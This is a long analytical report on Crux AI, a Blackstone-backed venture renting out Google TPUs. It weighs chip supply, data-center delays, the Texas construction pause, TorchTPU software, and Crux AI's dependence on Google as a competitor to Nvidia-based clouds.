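### Whether Google can deliver the chips

Crux AI has a firm order with Google, but no published terms give it priority over Google's other buyers, the largest of which is Anthropic. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that Anthropic's TPU agreement grows to 3.5 gigawatts of computing in 2027, seven times the size of Crux AI's first stage. Google expects to record in 2027 most of the revenue from the TPU hardware sales it has agreed so far, so its direct buyers will want many of their chips that year. The Stack doubted in the summer that the venture could find enough hardware without taking it from Google Cloud.

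Crux AI's order looks feasible, based on a rough estimate of the number of chips. If each TPU uses about one kilowatt, including its share of cooling and networking, Crux AI needs 500,000 of them. That is about 7% of the 7 million units that Morgan Stanley has projected TPU production will reach by 2028, according to MEXC. At the same rate, Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts would take another 3.5 million chips, but not all in one delivery.

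Google also has good reason to supply Crux AI on time, because it owns part of the company and would be embarrassed if the first independent business to rent out its chips ran short of them. A shortage would more likely delay the last of the 500 megawatts than stop the whole order. Chip supply is a bigger concern for the 2-gigawatt ramp, which would require about 2 million chips every year on the same assumption.

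Crux AI also has to time chip deliveries to match the opening of its halls, because it pays interest on chips that sit in storage and may owe rent on halls that are still waiting for chips.

### What Blackstone's other companies could add

In the May release, Gray praised Blackstone's "exceptional strength in energy and digital infrastructure". Blackstone's most useful holding for this project is QTS, which already has land, contractors, orders for electrical equipment and long relationships with American power companies. A new company would need years to acquire these, but QTS could lend or lease them to Crux AI immediately.

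However, no published report names QTS as a landlord or builder for Crux AI. Bloomberg's sources said that Blackstone had turned to consultants and allies to find new sites, and that Google had asked the heads of neoclouds it works with for help. If QTS had had 500 megawatts of suitable space free for 2027, the partners would have had little need to look elsewhere. Other tenants have probably claimed most of what QTS will finish next year.

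QTS might give Crux AI a place in its building schedule for 2028 or later. Even then, it would have to consider its other customers and its own investors, who would expect Crux AI to pay a market rent. AirTrunk operates mainly outside America, so it can do little to help with the first stage. The 15 gigawatts that Gray mentioned in July is also a worldwide figure, and he didn't say how much of it would be available in America in 2027.

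Blackstone backs Tallgrass, Crusoe's partner at a Wyoming site meant for Crux AI. Tallgrass's gas pipelines in the area could have supplied generators at the site, so that the data center didn't have to wait for the grid. This is the only site meant for Crux AI that reports connect with a Blackstone energy company, and Google has now bought it.

On-site power has its own delays. A Financial Times report from April, summarized by Delfineo (2026), listed the industry's bottlenecks as slow permits and shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid capacity, electricians and pipefitters. Remote sites were paying up to 30% more for labor. Owning a pipeline secures the fuel, but Crux AI would still need the turbines and the people to install them.

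### How other projects have done

The best comparison for Crux AI is a campus in Abilene, Texas, that Crusoe built for Oracle and OpenAI. Crusoe began building the first phase, about 200 megawatts, in June 2024 and planned to switch it on in the first half of 2025, according to Converge Digest (2025). The first two buildings had power within a year, according to StorageNewsletter's *Crusoe and Lancium Announce 1.0 Gigawatt AI Data Center Campus*. Crusoe, the developer that Google reportedly stopped trusting in Wyoming, therefore met its first deadline in Texas.

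Crusoe started the other six buildings on the campus in March 2025 and expected them to be running by mid-2026. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* reported that only two of the eight buildings were complete in the spring of 2026. OpenAI and Oracle gave up on expanding the site further because the extra power was at least a year away.

Other large projects have made less progress. In April, gentic.news (2026) described satellite images of two Texas sites meant for OpenAI. At the larger one, in Shackelford County, builders had cleared six of ten plots and were working on one. The whole campus was due late in the year. Oracle and OpenAI said their projects were on schedule.

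| Project | Size | Planned date | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first two buildings | About 200 MW | First half of 2025 | Power within a year of the start |
| Abilene, next six buildings | About 1,000 MW | Mid-2026 | None complete in spring 2026 |
| Shackelford County | 1,400 MW | Late 2026 | Work on one building in April 2026, with 2027 more realistic for the first |
| Giga Energy, Hunt County | 60 MW | Spring 2027 | Under construction since July 2026 |
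| Hut 8 | 200 MW | Second quarter of 2027 | Lease signed December 2026 |

A project can also stall altogether. Fermi America, backed by allies of President Trump, planned what would have been the world's largest data center, in Texas. By April 2026, delays had stalled the project, the company's chief executive had left, and its shares had fallen 75% in six months, according to Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026).

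Industry-wide surveys look worse than these few cases. SynMax estimated in April that almost 40% of American projects due in 2026 could be more than three months late. *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), by the Oxford Smith School and the financial services firm Marex, gives a similar figure. JPMorgan found in May that builders had yet to start on more than 60% of the capacity planned for 2027.

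SemiAnalysis objects that most of the supposedly delayed projects were never likely to be built. Developers announce campuses without customers or power, and analysts then count them as late when nothing happens. SemiAnalysis leaves such projects out of its forecasts, and says the delay stories have not changed those forecasts. It accepts that some delays are real, and one of its categories is new companies that announce unrealistic dates.

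The two views can be reconciled, because SynMax also found that projects that break ground now finish five months faster than they used to. The long delays are concentrated among projects that are still mostly plans, while those under construction do fairly well. Crux AI is a new company with an ambitious date, but it has funding, a willing chip supplier and experienced managers. How quickly it is likely to finish depends on how much of its capacity has broken ground, which nobody outside the company knows.

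### Texas and local opposition

On August 3 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause on new data centers while the state studied how their owners pay for electricity. The order mattered to the whole industry because Texas had more space and faster grid connections than most states. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is auditing 250 to 300 projects with a combined demand of about 200 gigawatts, according to Universal Asset Owners' *Texas Just Discovered It Has a Veto Over the AI Build* (2026). On August 14 ERCOT told regulators that the audit would take several months but less than nine.

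If the audit took all of that time, a project could be waiting until mid-May 2027. That would leave Crux AI seven and a half months, slightly less than Giga Energy has allowed for a data center an eighth of the size. A Texas site that needs the state's clearance is effectively ruled out for the first stage. The federal Energy Information Administration drew a similar conclusion about the state as a whole and cut its forecast for growth in Texas electricity demand in 2027 from 14% to 6%.

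The pause has had less effect on projects that were already under way. Giga Energy began work in Hunt County in July, weeks before the order, and in November it still expected to finish in the spring. If Crux AI took space in Texas buildings that were started before the order, it could still use them in 2027.

Local opposition also does the most harm to projects that don't have permits yet, because a council can refuse to rezone land but has few ways to stop a finished data center from changing tenants. Residents worry about power bills, water and roads, and in Hunt County they and their officials have been debating all three. Bloomberg reported that organized campaigns were pushing politicians to examine projects more closely, and that data centers had become a prominent issue before the November elections.

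Opposition mainly narrows the choice of sites for the first 500 megawatts and raises the price of those that already have approval. It is a larger threat to the expansion to 2 gigawatts, which would need a steady supply of new sites, so Duong's work on relations with neighbors will matter more in 2028 than in 2027.

### The odds with several sites

According to Bloomberg's sources, executives at the venture accept that a data center project now has a 50% chance of meeting its delivery date, down from 90% three years ago. If that is right, whether Crux AI can have 500 megawatts running in 2027 depends heavily on how many spare sites it can afford.

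Suppose Crux needs five sites of 100 megawatts each. The table gives the chance that at least five are on time, assuming that a delay at one site doesn't affect the others.

| Sites under way | If each has a 90% chance | If each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 3% |
| 6 | 89% | 11% |
| 8 | over 99% | 36% |
| 10 | over 99% | 62% |
| 12 | over 99% | 81% |

Three years ago, one spare site was nearly enough. Now Crux AI would have to pursue ten sites, with twice the capacity it has promised, to have a better than even chance of running 500 megawatts in 2027. That makes the list of 29 candidates look like ordinary caution. Spare sites are expensive if they all succeed, but Crux AI hopes to grow well past 500 megawatts and could use the extra space in 2028.

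Real sites share some risks. The Texas pause affected several at once, and a shortage of TPUs would affect them all, so spare sites give less protection than they do in the table. But a site can miss its own date and still open within the year. A hall due in May 2027 could open four months late, in September, and still count toward Crux AI's target.

Falling one site short would also do limited damage. If ten sites each have an even chance of opening on time, the chance that at least four do is 83%. Four sites would supply 400 megawatts, enough for Meta's reported 375-megawatt lease, but customers for the remaining capacity would have to wait until 2028.

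## Whether the venture makes TPUs a real alternative to Nvidia's chips

Crux AI will make TPUs somewhat easier to rent in 2027, but it is too small and too dependent on Google to make them a real alternative to Nvidia's chips by itself. Anthropic and Meta already use both kinds of chip and didn't need Crux AI to start doing so. For companies that have only used GPUs, Google's TorchTPU software probably matters more than Crux AI because it removes much of the work of switching.

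TPUs would be a real alternative to GPUs, even without replacing them, if a customer could move its programs over at a reasonable cost, get similar value for money, and change sellers if unhappy with the first.

### Where customers can get TPUs

On Alphabet's October earnings call, Kurian said Google was now placing TPUs in customers' data centers and supplying them to other cloud providers, as well as renting them out itself (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). The other providers include Oracle and Crux AI.

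| Channel | Who owns the chips | Who provides the building | Who deals with the customer | How Google gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google | Rent or usage fees, over years |
| Direct sale | The customer | The customer | Google | A purchase price, then support fees |
| Oracle's cloud, from 2027 | Presumably Oracle | Presumably Oracle | Oracle | Presumably a purchase price |
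| Crux AI | Crux AI | Crux AI or its landlords | Crux AI | A purchase price, support fees and a share of any profit |

Google first recorded revenue from direct TPU sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. By the third quarter, these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth, although rentals and other cloud services still brought in the vast majority of its revenue. Alphabet also has many more TPUs waiting to be sold. Its inventory, mainly TPU hardware and devices such as Pixel phones, rose from $2.4 billion in December 2025 to $10 billion in June.

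Google sells complete systems, which include the chips, the optical network that connects them, and the software that translates customers' programs. It probably earns less on each dollar of these sales than on its cloud business. Morgan Stanley assumes a gross margin of 30%, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the systems, but before overheads such as research and sales staff. Google Cloud as a whole kept 36% of its third-quarter revenue after all of these costs.

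Oracle plans to offer TPUs in 2027 and will be the first rival to Google's cloud to have them, according to *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (Hale, 2026). Oracle could do more for the reputation of TPUs than Crux AI, which has only TPUs to offer. Oracle already rents out Nvidia's GPUs on a large scale, so its customers could try both chips without changing supplier, and it has no reason to recommend TPUs to a customer who would be better off with GPUs.

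Anthropic's chip purchases through Broadcom are hard to classify in the table. Google supported Fluidstack, which houses those chips, by guaranteeing billions of dollars of leases and debt, according to The Information's *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs Amid Google’s Push*. Google has promised similar backstops for Crux AI.

### How large Crux AI is beside Google's other commitments

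The Information reported that Anthropic has committed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (Mishra, 2026). The figure comes from one unnamed person, and Reuters could not verify it. If the figure is right, Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of the backlog Google had disclosed in April. Crux AI's $16.8 billion contract is about a twelfth the size of Anthropic's reported commitment.

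Alphabet is also investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, so some of the money Anthropic spends on Google's chips may have come from Google. But $200 billion is five times that maximum, and Anthropic has to get the rest from its customers and other investors.

| Commitment or estimate | Size |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's TPU capacity in 2027 | 3.5 gigawatts |
| All of Google's direct sales of TPU systems in 2027, as Morgan Stanley estimates them | 3.2 gigawatts |
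| Crux AI's target for 2027 | 0.5 gigawatts |
| Meta's likely share of that target | 0.375 gigawatts |
| What Crux AI would have left for everyone else | 0.125 gigawatts |

Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts and Morgan Stanley's 3.2 gigawatts may partly overlap, so adding them could count some capacity twice. Morgan Stanley expected direct sales of 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028.

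The last row matters most here. Meta could get TPUs without Crux AI. Faisal reports that Meta is close to a separate deal with Google Cloud, and ServerNews lists it among the companies that will receive TPUs directly. Companies too small to buy and run their own systems most need an independent TPU cloud. If Meta signs and Crux AI meets its target, Crux AI will have about 125 megawatts for them in 2027.

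Morgan Stanley's forecast of $84 billion in revenue from 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems implies a price of about $26 million a megawatt. At that price, Crux AI's order would cover about 640 megawatts, so part of the order may be for capacity after the first stage.

Google's TPU customer base is still narrow by Nvidia's standards, and a few very large buyers account for most of the capacity. Kurian said in October that Google had over 100 "significant" TPU customers, all of whom start on Google's own cloud. Less than two weeks later, Vahdat put the total at nearly 100, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities.

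### What keeps customers on Nvidia's chips

Before Crux AI, Google tried to get existing neoclouds to offer TPUs. In 2025 it discussed placing them alongside GPUs in data centers run by companies including CoreWeave and Crusoe, but The Information reported that the talks largely made little progress. In the spring of 2026, executives from Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave all said they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon. Chuck Fisher, Lambda's chief financial officer, expressed the company's loyalty to Nvidia by saying "We bleed green", a reference to Nvidia's color.

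Neoclouds favor GPUs partly for commercial reasons. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said the company puts each dollar and megawatt where it expects the highest risk-adjusted return for the longest time. Even if the share of customers who want GPUs fell from 99% to 90%, a cloud company would still do best by concentrating on GPUs. A neocloud that fills 100 megawatts with GPUs can approach nearly every AI company, and it has many other prospects if one tenant leaves. If it chose TPUs instead, it would have far fewer possible tenants, most of them already Google's customers.

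But these executives have reason to favor Nvidia, which is the main supplier of all three companies and a key investor in them, and also rents GPUs from some of them. A neocloud that began promoting a rival chip might worry about waiting longer for Nvidia's next one. Their refusal is therefore weaker evidence about what customers want than a refusal from companies without such ties would be.

Robbins also pointed out, more convincingly, that the largest users of TPUs (Google, Anthropic and Meta) are among the largest buyers of GPUs. All three have added TPUs without giving up Nvidia's chips, and Google even rents Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX. Anthropic also runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips.

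For most other customers, the biggest obstacle is software. More than 85% of AI applications use PyTorch, a free toolkit for building and running AI models, according to estimates cited in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold on AI* (Wheatley, 2026). Meta created PyTorch in 2016, when researchers already preferred Nvidia's GPUs. Its developers concentrated on making it work well with those GPUs, and continued to do so after Meta handed it to the nonprofit Linux Foundation in 2022. A new AI company that downloads a published model and follows the usual instructions will therefore use GPUs by default.

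GPUs are also available from many companies. A customer unhappy with CoreWeave can move to Nebius, Lambda, Amazon or Microsoft and run the same programs there. Until this year, a TPU customer unhappy with Google Cloud had no comparable alternative. Some companies therefore avoided TPUs even when the price was good, because a supplier that knows its customers can't leave has little reason to keep prices low. Crux AI and Oracle can help most with this problem.

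TPUs and GPUs are both scarce, but dozens of sellers have GPUs, while Google makes TPUs partly for its own products. A company that builds its business on TPUs has to trust that Google will still have some to spare in three years.

### What TorchTPU changes

Google released TorchTPU on October 20, 2026. According to Wheatley, it lets developers run existing PyTorch programs on TPUs by changing a few settings, without rewriting the code.

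A PyTorch program describes a model as a series of operations, such as multiplying or adding two grids of numbers. The program usually doesn't specify how the chip should carry out each operation. PyTorch looks that up in a library written for the chip it is running on. For GPUs, that library is built on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which thousands of engineers have been improving for well over a decade. TorchTPU provides the same kind of library for TPUs, so the same operations run on a TPU when the developer tells PyTorch to use one.

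Without it, a team moving to TPUs often rewrote its model in JAX. The team had to check that the new version gave the same answers as the old one, retrain its engineers, and maintain both versions if it still used GPUs. Google also offered an older adapter for PyTorch, but programs often needed changes to run well with it.

Google worked with several companies whose tools are built on PyTorch, including Meta, Hugging Face (which distributes published models), and the start-ups behind vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running finished models. Developers can now use Hugging Face's tools and vLLM directly on TPUs, according to Google Cloud's *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October*. Much of the early benefit may be in running models, because a company that uses a standard model through vLLM has written little code of its own that could break.

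Several obstacles remain:

- **Hand-written GPU code.** Laboratories often write their own instructions for the steps that take the most time. These are written for the GPU's processors, and someone has to rewrite them for the TPU.
- **Speed.** A program that runs correctly may still run slowly. Engineers have to decide how to divide the work among thousands of chips, and the best division for Nvidia's network may be a poor one for Google's.
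- **Experience.** An engineer who has spent years finding faults on GPUs will take longer to find them on TPUs.
- **Supply.** Software doesn't add any chips or data centers, and TPUs were already in short supply when Google released it.

TorchTPU also makes it easier for customers to leave TPUs. If a program runs on either chip with a few changed settings, a customer can switch back to GPUs just as easily. Amazon announced TorchNeuron, a similar product for its Trainium chips, in the same week. Amazon also contributed code to PyTorch that separates some of PyTorch's main features from Nvidia's hardware, which should help every rival chip.

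This is probably good news for Crux AI overall. Its largest risk is finding new customers for old TPUs after Meta's lease ends in 2032, and by then many more companies may be able to use them. But those companies could also use everyone else's old chips, so Crux AI would have to compete on price.

Boroditsky, the Nebius executive, expects something similar in the long run. He told The Information that several companies were developing cloud software to let customers use different kinds of chip, and that he expected "a lot more diversity". He compared the change to the one in ordinary processors, a market where Intel once had a similar hold.

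### Cost and speed

Google's and Nvidia's chips have similar published specifications. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion low-precision operations a second, within 3% of the figure for Ironwood, a TPU of roughly the same age. The two chips also have similar amounts of memory. Those speeds are maximums, and real programs run well below them because the chips spend time waiting for data. Crux AI will open with TPUs newer than Ironwood, which will compete with GPUs newer than the B200.

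Purchase prices don't clearly favor either chip. At 480 GPUs per megawatt and $3 million per 72-GPU rack, the figures used earlier, Nvidia's racks cost about $20 million per megawatt. Morgan Stanley's estimate for TPU systems is $26 million, but that includes optical networking between racks, some of which a GPU buyer might have to pay for separately. The two estimates may also measure a megawatt differently.

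Kurian has argued that TPUs pay back their cost faster than GPUs do, according to Haranas. He sells TPUs, so a customer would want to check that claim by running its own programs on both chips and comparing the cost of finishing the same job. That cost depends on the rent and on how much of each chip's maximum speed the program reaches.

Suppose a GPU rents for $4 an hour and a TPU with the same maximum speed rents for $3. A team that has spent years tuning its program for GPUs reaches 40% of that speed on them, but only 30% when it first moves to TPUs. The TPU costs a quarter less per hour and does a quarter less work, so the team saves nothing. If the team later reaches 40% on TPUs, each job will cost 25% less than on GPUs.

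Whether that saving justifies the cost of moving depends on how much the customer spends on computing. If moving takes $10 million of engineers' time, a laboratory that spends $400 million a year on computing saves $100 million a year and recovers the cost in about five weeks. A start-up that spends $4 million a year saves $1 million a year and would need ten years. This helps explain why a few very large companies use most of the TPUs and small ones rarely ask for them. If TorchTPU reduced the cost of moving to $1 million, the start-up would need only one year, and many more companies would find it worth trying.

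Even if TPUs cost the same as Nvidia's chips, large customers have another reason to learn to use them, because being able to switch strengthens their position when they negotiate with Nvidia. They don't have to move much of their work, as long as Nvidia believes they could. Meta or Anthropic could therefore get lower GPU prices because of TPUs, and those savings would not appear in Crux AI's results.

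### How independent Crux AI is from Google

Blackstone's majority stake prevents Google from deciding alone how Crux AI is run. But Google has influence as supplier, part-owner and guarantor, and Google Cloud competes with Crux AI for tenants. Google presumably knows what Crux AI pays for hardware, a large part of its costs, while Crux AI is unlikely to know Google's costs.

Google has more bargaining power than Crux AI over chip prices. The $16.8 billion contract probably sets the price of the first order, but Crux AI will need more chips to grow and to replace those it has. A neocloud that finds Nvidia too expensive can threaten to buy GPUs from AMD instead, but Crux AI can't get TPUs without Google's agreement, because Google designs them.

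Google Cloud also gets its TPUs more cheaply than Crux AI does. If Google earns a 30% gross margin on Crux AI's $16.8 billion order, that margin is about $5 billion, or $1 billion a year over five years. On the assumptions used earlier, Crux AI needs about $7.5 billion a year in rent to cover its costs. If the whole order is for the first 500 megawatts, Google Cloud could therefore charge about 13% less than Crux AI for the same machines and still break even, assuming its other costs were the same.

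Google has little reason to compete with Crux AI for customers while it is short of capacity. A surplus would give it more reason, because Google earns more from a customer in its own data centers than from one that goes to Crux AI. But if Crux AI failed, Google might have to pay out on its backstops and would lose a large buyer of TPUs. So Google has a reason to keep Crux AI in business, though not to let it become a strong competitor.

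Google also decides how to divide its TPUs when there aren't enough. Management told an analyst on Alphabet's July call that frontier AI comes first, according to StatementDog's Chinese summary, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That could favor Google's own Gemini models or outside laboratories such as Anthropic. Crux AI might benefit indirectly if its tenant were a company like Meta, which builds its own advanced models, but a smaller tenant would have less of a claim to priority.

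Crux AI would be in a stronger position if it could also buy other chips, such as GPUs or Trainium, because it could then refuse a bad price from Google. In its May release, Blackstone described only a TPU service and didn't say whether Crux AI has to buy from Google alone. This hardly matters for the first stage, since the bank loan is for TPUs and the first order has been placed, but it would matter for later data centers. An order from a second chip designer, even a small one, would be the clearest sign that Crux AI was independent.

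### What a second seller gives a customer

Crux AI can be useful to customers even while it depends on Google, because it will have its own buildings, power supply, staff and contracts. Renting TPUs from both Google Cloud and Crux AI would protect a company against some problems, but not all.

| Problem | Whether renting from Crux AI would help |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud has no space left | Yes, if Crux AI has some |
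| A Google Cloud data center loses power | Yes |
| Google Cloud raises its rents | For a while, until Google also raises the price of chips |
| Google can't get enough TPUs made | No |
| A chip or Google's software has a serious fault | No |

Moving between Google Cloud and Crux AI should be fairly easy, and much less work than moving to GPUs, because the chips and most of the software will be the same. A customer leaving Google Cloud would have to copy its data, replace any other Google Cloud services that its programs use, such as databases, and learn whatever software Crux AI adds for reserving and monitoring machines.

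Some customers may also prefer not to run their most valuable models in a competitor's data centers. Meta and Anthropic, for example, both compete with Google in AI. At Crux AI, employees of a company other than Google would maintain the machines, though Google would still supply the software and might have to help with difficult repairs. Customers who care about this would need to check in the contract who can access their models and records.

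Buyers of GPUs have this problem too. CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda all depend on Nvidia, so a fault in its chips or a rise in its prices would affect all three. But they compete with one another, and Nvidia makes most of its money from selling chips, so it gains when they all grow. Crux AI's customers will have two or three places to rent TPUs in 2027, and the largest will be Google, which designs the chips.

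### Nvidia's ventures

Nvidia also invests in companies that help spread its chips. In June the investment firm KKR launched Helix Digital Infrastructure with more than $10 billion from KKR, Nvidia, the Kuwait Investment Authority and the power company Vistra, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS’ Former CEO Launches New AI Infrastructure Startup Helix Digital*. Helix's chief executive is Adam Selipsky, who used to run Amazon's cloud business.

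Crux AI and Helix each have backing from a large investment firm and a chip designer, and a chief executive from a giant cloud company. But Helix plans to develop data centers, power plants, transmission lines and fiber connections for hyperscalers. It hasn't announced a plan to buy chips and rent out computing, as Crux AI will. If chips lose their value quickly, Helix should suffer less than Crux AI, because it can lease its buildings and power to another tenant.

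Nvidia also has a smaller role in Helix than Google has in Crux AI. It is one of four founding investors, and it will help Helix build data centers that follow DSX, Nvidia's standard design for AI sites. Nvidia presumably hopes that hyperscalers will fill those data centers with its GPUs, but Helix's target customers include Google and Amazon, which design their own chips and may install some of them there.

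Among the companies Nvidia backs, CoreWeave is a closer match for Crux AI, since it also rents out computing and has its chip supplier as an investor. Customers were already asking for GPUs, so Nvidia could support CoreWeave and many others like it, and could then invest in Helix to deal with the next shortage, of buildings and power. Google is still at the earlier stage. Established neoclouds declined its offer of TPUs, and Google went to Blackstone for the money to start a new one.
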